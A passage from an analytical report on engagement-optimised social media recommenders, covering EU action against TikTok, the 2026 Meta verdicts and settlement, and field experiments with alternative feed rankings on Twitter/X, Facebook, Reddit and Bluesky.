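TikTok rejected these findings too. In a statement quoted in *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), it called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". But according to Martin, the Commission found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. That tap is the kind of deliberate signal that Shirali recommends. If the Commission is right, TikTok collects this signal but doesn't give it enough weight for users to control what they see.

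Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok concedes in its own 2025 risk report that repeated viewing of similar videos may harm wellbeing, even when each video is within the rules. TikTok uses models to break up such sequences. But it supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on the removal of videos that break its rules. Those figures don't measure whether users still see a series of permitted videos on the same sad theme. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

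Both findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply, and if the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, possibly in 2027. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the November finding as the fifth in proceedings that began in February 2024 and notes that TikTok has yet to face far-reaching consequences. The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

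The case is limited as evidence for the theory. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Repeated viewing of sad videos doesn't show that the viewer would rather not see them, since someone who is grieving may find them a comfort. And TikTok profits from viewing time, so the case can't show whether a company that cared only about its users would make the same mistake.

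### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones. The numbers in the example depend on this choice, because it gives no value to videos that the user watches on impulse after having had enough. If each of those videos gives a momentary pleasure worth $e$, and this counts too, the true value of the original version becomes $10-4(1-e)$, and that of the more moreish version becomes $10-9(1-e)$. The more moreish version is still worse if $e$ is below 1, but it is better if $e$ is above 1, because the pleasure is then worth more than whatever else the user would have done with the time.

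Some impulsive viewing surely passes that test, such as the nurse's silly videos after a night shift. If she had meant to read a serious book instead, she may have wanted to more out of guilt than judgement. Anwar and colleagues avoid the problem by letting enrichment stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or any other value that users really want to pursue. This is convenient in a theorem, but these values can conflict, and a platform would have to choose between them.

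There is good evidence that people's stated wishes differ from their choices. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, whose customers did not watch films in the order they had queued them, and an audit of Twitter in which users were more satisfied with political posts selected by stated preference. This difference doesn't show which is the better guide. Stated wishes share the weaknesses of surveys, and people may also describe the person they would like to be. In the temptation model, temptation partly affects even ratings. Anwar and colleagues assume only that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, which is plausible.

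The argument that platforms misread behaviour can hold even if stated wishes are sometimes wrong. It requires only that people sometimes act on impulse in ways they would undo on reflection, and that a company can't identify those cases from its logs. Most people who have stayed up too late with a phone will accept the first condition. How common such cases are is an empirical question that can't be settled with any of these models.

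Some behaviour avoids the weaknesses of both surveys and clicks. A person who sets a daily limit, turns off autoplay or schedules breaks is making a choice that takes some effort, at a moment when no video is playing. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more users adopt breaks as a platform optimises for engagement, the company can infer that the extra engagement is making them worse off. This method would miss people who don't know the settings exist or never get round to using them. But someone who accepts revealed preference can't easily dismiss this evidence, because a decision to limit viewing reveals a preference as much as the viewing does.

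## The view that the goal is the company's and is specified correctly

Many critics of social media think that calling a recommender's goal "misspecified" lets the company off too lightly, because the word implies that the company wanted one thing and asked its software for another. An advertising business makes money while people look at its screens, so a recommender that keeps them looking does what its owner wants. In their view, the fault lies in the company's business model. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told a federal jury in August that if users "step away from the product", Meta is "not going to make any money".

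The two diagnoses imply different behaviour. A company that chose the wrong goal by mistake can be expected to change it when it learns of the harm, but one that benefits from the goal will change little until someone makes it pay for the harm.

### What a minute is worth, and to whom

A platform funded by advertising earns roughly

$$R=N\times m\times a\times p$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $m$ the minutes each one spends, $a$ the number of ads per minute and $p$ the average price of an ad. If nothing else changes, 1% more minutes brings in 1% more revenue. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, so 1% is about $2 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, a launch that adds 0.2% to time spent across all its apps is worth $400 million a year. The true figure is probably lower, because advertisers don't raise their budgets just because people scroll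 for longer, and extra ads push down the price. But even a tenth of that would be $40 million for a few seconds of each user's day.

Much of the harm falls on people outside the company. A teenager who scrolls past midnight loses sleep, and her family and teachers deal with the effects the next day. In New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge found that problematic social media use was one cause of a youth mental health crisis in the state. He cited a psychiatrist who described children sleeping in emergency-room hallways while waiting for a psychiatric bed. He also acknowledged evidence that genes, family and neighbourhood affect mental health. Meta doesn't pay for its share of the harm, whatever that share is, unless a court or a government makes it do so.

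Competition makes restraint harder. The engineers at Kuaishou noted that a person can't spend the same minute on two platforms. Suppose two apps are each considering a time limit for teenagers. A limit earns an app 10 points from grateful parents and fewer lawsuits, but an app that sets one alone also loses 15 points' worth of users to its rival. If both set limits, each gains 10. If only one does, it ends up at −5 and its rival at +15. Each app therefore does better without a limit, whatever the other does, and both end up at zero. Managers who would prefer a gentler product have the same reason not to set a limit as managers who don't care.

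### Time spent in Meta's documents

Internal documents give some evidence of what Meta wanted. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) describes how Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer in Los Angeles, confronted Zuckerberg with old goal-setting documents and later "milestones". The milestones projected that daily Instagram use would rise by 15%, from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. These projections don't establish how long people actually spent on the app. Lanier contrasted the documents with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent.

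In response to the older documents, Zuckerberg said that Meta had since dropped such goals. He described the milestones for time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. He also testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, and disputed that the company profits by getting people to spend as much time as possible on its platforms.

Zuckerberg's defence is close to the theory of misspecification, since it treats value as the aim and time spent as a stand-in for it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "maximising engagement", and he denied only one of them, the use of time spent as a target for teams. A company can drop those targets and still reject product changes that reduce time spent.

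*Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports such a rejection, described at the federal trial in Oakland by George Volichenko, a former employee who worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023. His team wanted the "take a break" reminder switched on automatically for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature if they have to opt out of it. Management refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, meaning the metrics for how long and how often people use Meta's products. Meta made the reminder a default for teenagers after it launched separate teen accounts in 2024. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected that the states' lawyer was singling out one of many safety features.

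Volichenko's account is the best evidence in these cases for the incentive view, because the team understood the benefit and still put the metrics first. But it is one man's account of one decision, and a manager who sincerely believed that time spent measures value would also have refused.

Meta also knew something about the harm. An internal presentation from August 2022, cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, estimated that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours that probably displaced sleep.

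### When the goal fails the company too

Even if the goal is the company's, it is not specified correctly. Engagement over a fortnight is a proxy for both long-run profit and users' welfare, and it can fail to track both. An internal Meta presentation from May 2020, also cited by the New Mexico court, used arrows to show fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and then to less time spent. In Facebook's year-long test, however, people who received fewer notifications eventually spent more time on the app. A company that kept notifications high because of the presentation's reasoning would have annoyed its users and reduced the time they spent on the app.

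A much worse failure involved recommendations of accounts. Instagram suggests accounts similar to those that a user already follows, and internal tests in 2019 found that it also did this for people who followed children. In one assessment that the court cites, teenagers made up 26% of the accounts recommended to adults whom Meta classed as groomers. The recommender was good at matching people with their interests, but here that harmed other users. Meta had little to gain from these matches and a great deal to lose in court, so it's hard to believe the company wanted them. They look like ordinary misspecification, although incentives may have affected how quickly anyone fixed the problem.

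A company has a strong financial reason to close the gap between what its recommender maximises and what makes money over the long run, but much less reason to close the gap between what makes money and what is good for users, unless users respond by leaving or suing.

### The verdicts of March 2026

Thousands of users have sued, but the first jury verdict against Meta in 2026 came in a case brought by New Mexico over what the company had told the public. On 24 March, jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million.

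The judge had instructed the jury to count the people under 18 who used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. In effect, the jury was estimating how many young people's use did not reveal an informed preference. Its count equals about 42% of the average monthly number of teenagers using Instagram in the state between 2018 and 2024. However, many more teenagers will have used it at some point in those years, and the count is the jury's judgement rather than a survey result.

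The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms in the case of the 20-year-old woman, known as KGM. According to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

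In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. She also denied the companies a new trial, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Judge denies Google and Meta bid for new trial*. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, so a higher court could still reverse the result.

The New Mexico case had a second phase without a jury. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million, according to DW. PBS reports that he also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, but set no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

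### The August settlement

In the largest case, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August, and the company settled with 47 states eight days later, before a verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Meta puts the total at $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award to Texas.

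Part of Meta's payment and the strictest limits depend on what its rivals do. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta would owe the last part of the money only after TikTok and YouTube had each adopted matching restrictions and paid a matching sum. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists Snapchat among the rivals whose agreement would tighten the daily limit.

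| Term | As agreed | If rivals accept comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours on Instagram and Facebook combined, for five years | 60 minutes on each platform, for ten years |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the multistate group over ten years | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Under the settlement described in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, stop sending them notifications overnight and during school hours, and offer them a feed that isn't personalised. The apps will pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta has six months from 26 August to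 make the product changes.

The two-hour daily limit will mainly affect heavy users. Meta projected that the average Instagram user would spend 46 minutes a day on the app in 2026, though that average includes adults and excludes time on Facebook.

The condition on rivals fits the example of the two apps, in which a limit costs a company less when its competitors have one too. Meta agreed to a tighter limit and about $5 billion in extra payments if its rivals also accepted limits. It may also have judged that they never would, in which case the offer cost it nothing.

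The settlement doesn't cover claims by individuals and school districts. A second Los Angeles trial, due to start in the autumn, ended without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection in late October, as Law360 first reported in *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled on 2 November.

### Algorithms and other features

None of these outcomes shows the effect of the recommender alone. KGM's lawyers argued that infinite scroll and autoplay, among other features, kept her hooked, and the jury judged the design as a whole. Its verdict therefore doesn't show whether she would have been better off with the same app and a different ranking. The case also concerned one person, and civil juries decide only what is more likely than not. The companies blamed her difficulties on circumstances that predated her use of the apps, including her home life.

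The Santa Fe jury's verdict has even less to do with the algorithm, because a company can mislead people about a product whatever its ranking formula contains. Biedscheid's ruling is more relevant, since KANW (2026) reports that he based his nuisance finding partly on addictive algorithms. But he also discussed notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll, and didn't estimate how much harm each one does.

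A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict because companies settle to avoid risk, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Meta had told the court that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts called unlikely, if not impossible. But even a 1.2% chance of losing that much would mean an expected loss of nearly $17 billion, about the size of the settlement.

The settlement's terms also leave most of the recommender unchanged. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote critics who point out that infinite scroll and the default algorithms remain. Teenagers have to opt in to the non-personalised feed, and few will if Volichenko is right about opt-in features.

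Some critics think lawyers can't separate design from content. Mike Masnick argues this in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He is concerned about Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Los Angeles judge had let the case proceed because it was about "product design and other non-speech issues". Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram that keeps every feature but contains only videos of paint drying. He says nobody would get addicted to it, and concludes that the harm comes from the content.

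The thought experiment shows that design can't hook anyone without appealing content, but design may still make a difference once the content is there. A test of that would keep the posts the same and change how the app selects and presents them. Still, Masnick has found a real difficulty in regulating recommenders in particular, because a recommender's job is to choose content. A court can order a pause after 15 minutes without considering what is on the screen, but it can't judge a ranking so easily without considering the content.

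### Would a subscription service make the same error?

If advertising is the root of the problem, a service without it should behave better. We can test this with the person who has 16 waking hours. Her best alternative to the platform is worth 3.33, and we assume that each unit of value above that is worth $10 a month to her. An ad-funded platform that earns five cents an hour makes $12 a month if she uses it for eight hours a day, which is best for her, and $21 if she uses it for 14, the most she will put up with before leaving. A subscription service can charge her up to about $8.30 a month at eight hours a day, but nothing at 14, because she is then no better off than with the alternative. The subscription company therefore wants her to stop at eight hours.

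With these invented numbers, the advertising business earns two and a half times as much, so it wouldn't switch to subscriptions voluntarily. The example also assumes that both she and the company know what the service is worth to her. Real companies don't know this, so they infer it from behaviour. Netflix earns nothing extra when a subscriber on an ad-free plan watches another hour, yet its recommender's reward includes plays and play duration, presumably because people who watch a lot tend to renew. Netflix also sells a cheaper plan with ads, so it does have some advertising incentive to increase viewing. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is a clearer example, because it aims only at its users' welfare and can still misread their behaviour.

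A public service would have no subscribers to please and no ads to sell. It would still need a metric to decide which video to show next, and GroupLens's successors found that people won't rate everything. Its managers would also have to justify their budget, and if ministers judged them by audience size, time spent could become the goal again. The advantage of public funding is that managers could accept a fall in viewing without losing revenue, if their funders agreed. But the managers would also have to decide which viewing is worthwhile, and many people would rather not leave that to a state body.

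So the incentive view explains well why a company might leave a known problem unfixed, but it can't explain why services with better motives would use much the same measures.

### What each diagnosis implies for the remedy

If the goal is a mistake, better measurement should be enough, because the company will want to act on what it learns. The refusal to make "take a break" a default is a reason to doubt this. If platforms misread impulsive behaviour, pauses and easier ways for users to state their preferences should help, and a well-meaning company would adopt them without a court order. If the incentives are at fault, someone has to change what the company gains from each extra minute of use.

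The settlement's payments don't do that, because they are fixed and won't rise if teenagers spend more time on Instagram. They come to at most $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue but a lot compared with what Meta earns from teenagers, which is under about $2 billion a year by Zuckerberg's figure. The two-hour limit does change the incentive, since Meta can't earn anything from minutes it has to prevent, but Meta still earns as much as before from each minute below the limit. The remaining lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent, because their cost could grow with the harm.

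Penalties also have to exceed the gain from breaking the rules. Jurors in Oakland saw a passage about Meta's responses to regulators that included the sentence "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Instagram's director of product design testified that he didn't remember whether he had written it.

When an activity harms others, economists usually propose a tax equal to the harm. A tax on every minute of use or every ad would apply to all platforms, so no company would lose users to a rival by complying. To set the rate, a government would need to know how much harm an extra minute does, and to whom. A flat rate would charge the same for an hour of guitar lessons as for an hour of scrolling that the viewer regrets.

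## Whether users would choose a different feed

If feeds ranked for engagement appeal to impulse, as in the two-system model, people who stop to think about each post should want a different selection. Defenders of long-run engagement would expect users to be fairly content with their feeds, and a feed they liked better to keep them longer. Researchers have tested these predictions by asking people to rate posts from their own feeds, and by changing real users' feeds and recording what they did.

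### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X. They recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and had them install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological list reflects the user's choice of whom to follow, without algorithmic ranking.

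Participants then read both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about each party.

Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the engagement feed would express more anger than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Political tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers with a lower opinion of their opponents. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after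 tweets from the engagement feed, but also slightly happier.

The differences in satisfaction were much smaller. People wanted tweets from the engagement feed slightly more than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less than chronological political tweets, by 0.18. Again assuming a bell curve, people would prefer the engagement feed's tweet in about 52% of pairs overall and 45% of political pairs. Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so the extra time came with hardly any improvement in what people said they wanted, and with a worse selection of political tweets. These results fall far short of showing that users reject their feeds.

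Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest scorers made up the feed. This feed was bound to score at least as well as the other two on these ratings, because the researchers used them to choose it. The informative result was that it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and less partisanship and hostility.

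Most of the drop in hostility, though, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed became less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from opponents. Asking people what they want can thus produce a calmer but more one-sided feed. Many tweets had tied scores, and the researchers made a small change by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This cut hostile content sharply without shifting the feed towards the reader's own side.

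The pool of tweets was tiny, and half of it came from Twitter's engagement ranking. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from their political opponents, and a platform could search far more posts to find them.

People can also approve of a feed that misinforms them. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read three short posts on each, and stated their beliefs again. Posts popular with the reader's own political camp left beliefs more polarised and less accurate than any other selection did, yet readers found these posts more "insightful". Engagement in the experiment was measured by upvotes, which are closer to approval than clicks or viewing time are, so the results are a warning about ranking by approval as much as by engagement.

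### Chronological and random feeds

Some users have already chosen a different feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of active American users of X in the summer of 2023, when the app offered both an algorithmic and a chronological feed. About 24% were using the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed was the default, so these users had switched away from it. They were older and better educated on average than the rest, and more likely to use X for news. The others may have preferred the algorithmic feed or never considered switching.

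The researchers then randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those who had started on the algorithm, switching it off lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on wellbeing.

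Opinions did change, but only when people switched the algorithm on. They moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no such effect, probably because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. Users new to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, and people generally kept following the accounts they had found through it after they went back to a chronological feed. This also complicates the Twitter audit, because tweets from followed accounts partly reflect the algorithm's past recommendations.

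During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less incivility. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

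In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced some users' personalised feeds with random posts. Those users saw 27% less toxic content but used the platform 35% less. Personalised ranking evidently offers something people come for, whether or not they would endorse it on reflection.

These experiments remove the ranking without putting a better one in its place, so they can't show what would be lost by switching to a well-designed alternative. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, tested one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that users had a positive experience with a chronological feed and with one designed to play down extreme users, and that both showed them less contentious content than an engagement-based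 feed. According to a summary of the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement-based feed reduced people's enjoyment of Bluesky after the 2024 election. But the researchers built that feed themselves, and it may have been much worse at finding enjoyable posts than one a large company has refined for years.

### Hiding or demoting hostile posts

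A more targeted approach leaves the platform's ranking in place and changes only how it treats harmful posts. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a guide to doing this with a browser extension, without the platform's help.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. They recruited most of their 742 participants through Twitter adverts. A classifier estimated what share of people would call a post or comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything with an estimate above 30%, which was about 7% of what the treated group would have seen.

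Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and participants saw 27% fewer ads there. An index of engagement across all three platforms also fell. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A company that removes toxic posts may therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals that don't.

The researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out why toxic posts hold attention. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, though this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. Some evidence suggested that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, so they may have disliked what they had clicked on. Profanity did not change the amount they asked for, and people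 found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. Users may therefore regret reading some kinds of toxic posts but not others.

Demoting posts is gentler than hiding them, because users who scroll far enough still see them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested demotion on X with 1,256 participants in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and marked posts that showed at least four. These made up about a tenth of the average feed. For a week, a browser extension moved the marked posts down the feed for one group. In a parallel experiment, it added more such posts to the feed.

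People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness out of 100, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to X.

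Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on likes, reposts, visits or time spent when the extension demoted hostile posts. This is only limited evidence that a platform could demote such posts without losing engagement. Users liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%, which are drops of 16% and 38%. In an experiment of this size, these drops could easily be chance, but they could also be real losses that a platform would refuse to accept.

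### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test of alternative rankings so far. The team held a competition for algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The final experiment tested three rankings from the competition and two that the organisers chose. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied them to volunteers' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

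Two of the rankings use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the project. "Uprank bridging" moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second version also moves down insults, moral outrage and similar content. "Challenging stereotypes" replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defy expectations, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. "Diverse approval" replaces posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicts both Republicans and Democrats will value. "Add news" inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the person has seen before.

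The main outcome was affective polarisation, or dislike of people because they support the other party. The researchers measured it with an index based on how warmly participants felt towards each party's voters and how comfortable they were having friends from each. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points, from around 40. This change would be hard to notice in everyday life, though the researchers compare it to undoing two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation.

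Stray and colleagues also report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They call the effects on engagement "small and sometimes positive". But participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so active time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. These changes are far larger than the 0.1% that a typical improvement adds to watch time at Kuaishou.

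The rankings differed considerably. In the table, asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level, and a negative number for experience means people reported worse experiences.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
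| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones has the best overall record. It reduced polarisation, had no clear effect on people's experience, and raised time on X by about 16%, though it lowered time on Facebook by almost 7%. The earlier experiment that hid toxic posts had reduced engagement on both platforms. The different result on X could come from promoting bridging posts as well as demoting toxic ones, or from changes to X after Elon Musk bought it.

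Outsiders increased the time users spent on X by rearranging posts, which should not have been possible if X's own ranking already maximised it. They may have succeeded because X ranks posts by a weighted mix of the actions it predicts users will take, which does not necessarily maximise time spent. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says, "No, we don't know why we see this particular pattern."

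Chance may explain part of the changes in time spent on Facebook and X. Before the rankings changed, people assigned to the new rankings spent about 1.1 minutes a day more on Facebook than the control group and 0.9 minutes less on X. The analysis compares each group's change from its own starting point, but unusually high or low use tends to move back towards the average. This alone would make the new rankings appear to reduce time on Facebook and increase it on X, though it wouldn't explain the result for Reddit.

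The reported effects on time for all five rankings combined match those for the two bridging rankings alone to within a thousandth of a minute, even though the other three had quite different effects. A simple average of the five effects would be a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a loss of 0.12 on Reddit and a gain of 0.13 on X. The match could be a coincidence of how the analysis weights the groups, or a mistake in the tables. Until the researchers explain it, the results for individual rankings are a better guide than the combined ones.

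### When a better ranking feels worse

Participants in the Challenge also reported whether, in the previous two weeks on each platform, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The combined index worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, a larger shift than the improvement in polarisation. "Add news" and "challenging stereotypes" accounted for most of the decline.

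The team suggests some reasons. News is often upsetting, and people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. Both rankings also added posts from accounts users didn't follow, and "challenging stereotypes" removed other posts to make room, perhaps including some that people valued. The team also had no chance to refine the rankings with test users first, as a company would.

"Add news" had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and the largest harm to users' experience. None of the five rankings was based on asking participants what they wanted to see. The researchers chose a value that platforms neglect and improved it slightly, but they made users' experience slightly worse. The theory of misspecified goals predicts this result for any goal that leaves something out, including a well-meant one.

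Time spent was a poor guide to these effects. Under the "challenging stereotypes" ranking, participants reported worse experiences overall but spent more time on X. The index covers all three platforms, so their experience of X may not have worsened. But a company that measured only time spent would have judged this ranking a success on X and a failure on Facebook.

The second disappointing result was that the new rankings did not measurably improve wellbeing. The researchers used a standard questionnaire that asks how often people have recently felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Scores changed by −0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes effects larger than about 0.04 in either direction. If changing the order of posts could make people substantially happier, six months should have been long enough to see some sign of it.

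However, the experiment affected only a small part of participants' social media use. Over half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a platform changed every feed on every device. Deactivation experiments, in which people leave a platform altogether, test a much larger change.

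### Phones, volunteers and creators

All the extension experiments that changed feeds share this limit, because extensions can't alter phone apps. They may also mismeasure time use. Someone who finds Facebook duller on a laptop might switch to a phone, and the recorded drop would then overstate the real one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked for this on Twitter and found that participants also posted less from their phones, which suggests that people weren't switching devices, at least on Twitter.

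Another problem is that the Challenge relied on volunteers. It screened more than 250,000 people, and about 17,000 installed the extension. Just over half of those kept it for a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar with the new and old rankings, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But people who accept $10 to let researchers rearrange their feeds may not react like other users. The sample also leaned Democratic, as did the Twitter audit's.

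The experiments can't show how creators would respond either. If a whole platform rewarded bridging posts, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them, which Stray and colleagues expect would increase the benefits. The toxicity experiment offers some support for such indirect effects. When participants saw fewer toxic posts, their own posts were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. But as with clickbait, creators could learn to game the measure by faking compassion or adding a token personal story.

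Engagement might fall less if a platform made the change itself. The extensions mostly had to work with the few dozen posts the platform had already selected for engagement, or with a limited stock of posts the researchers had gathered. A company could search its entire collection for posts that are both constructive and interesting to a particular person, and it could test hundreds of versions, as it does with its own rankings. That would be the obvious next experiment for Facebook, where most of the alternatives in these studies reduced time spent.

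No study in this report let people use two feeds for a few weeks each and then make an informed choice about which to keep. Some members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, a project that will offer a similar choice by letting people on Bluesky and related apps select from a variety of feeds or create their own. Its first users will probably be people who already dislike engagement ranking, so a fair test would have to offer a random sample of users the choice between two feeds, with neither as the default.

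## Whether time on the platforms lowers wellbeing

To find out whether social media lowers wellbeing, economists have paid people to stop using a platform for a few weeks. On average, people who stop feel slightly better. Researchers disagree about whether such a small effect matters and whether the recommender contributes to it.

### Paying people to leave

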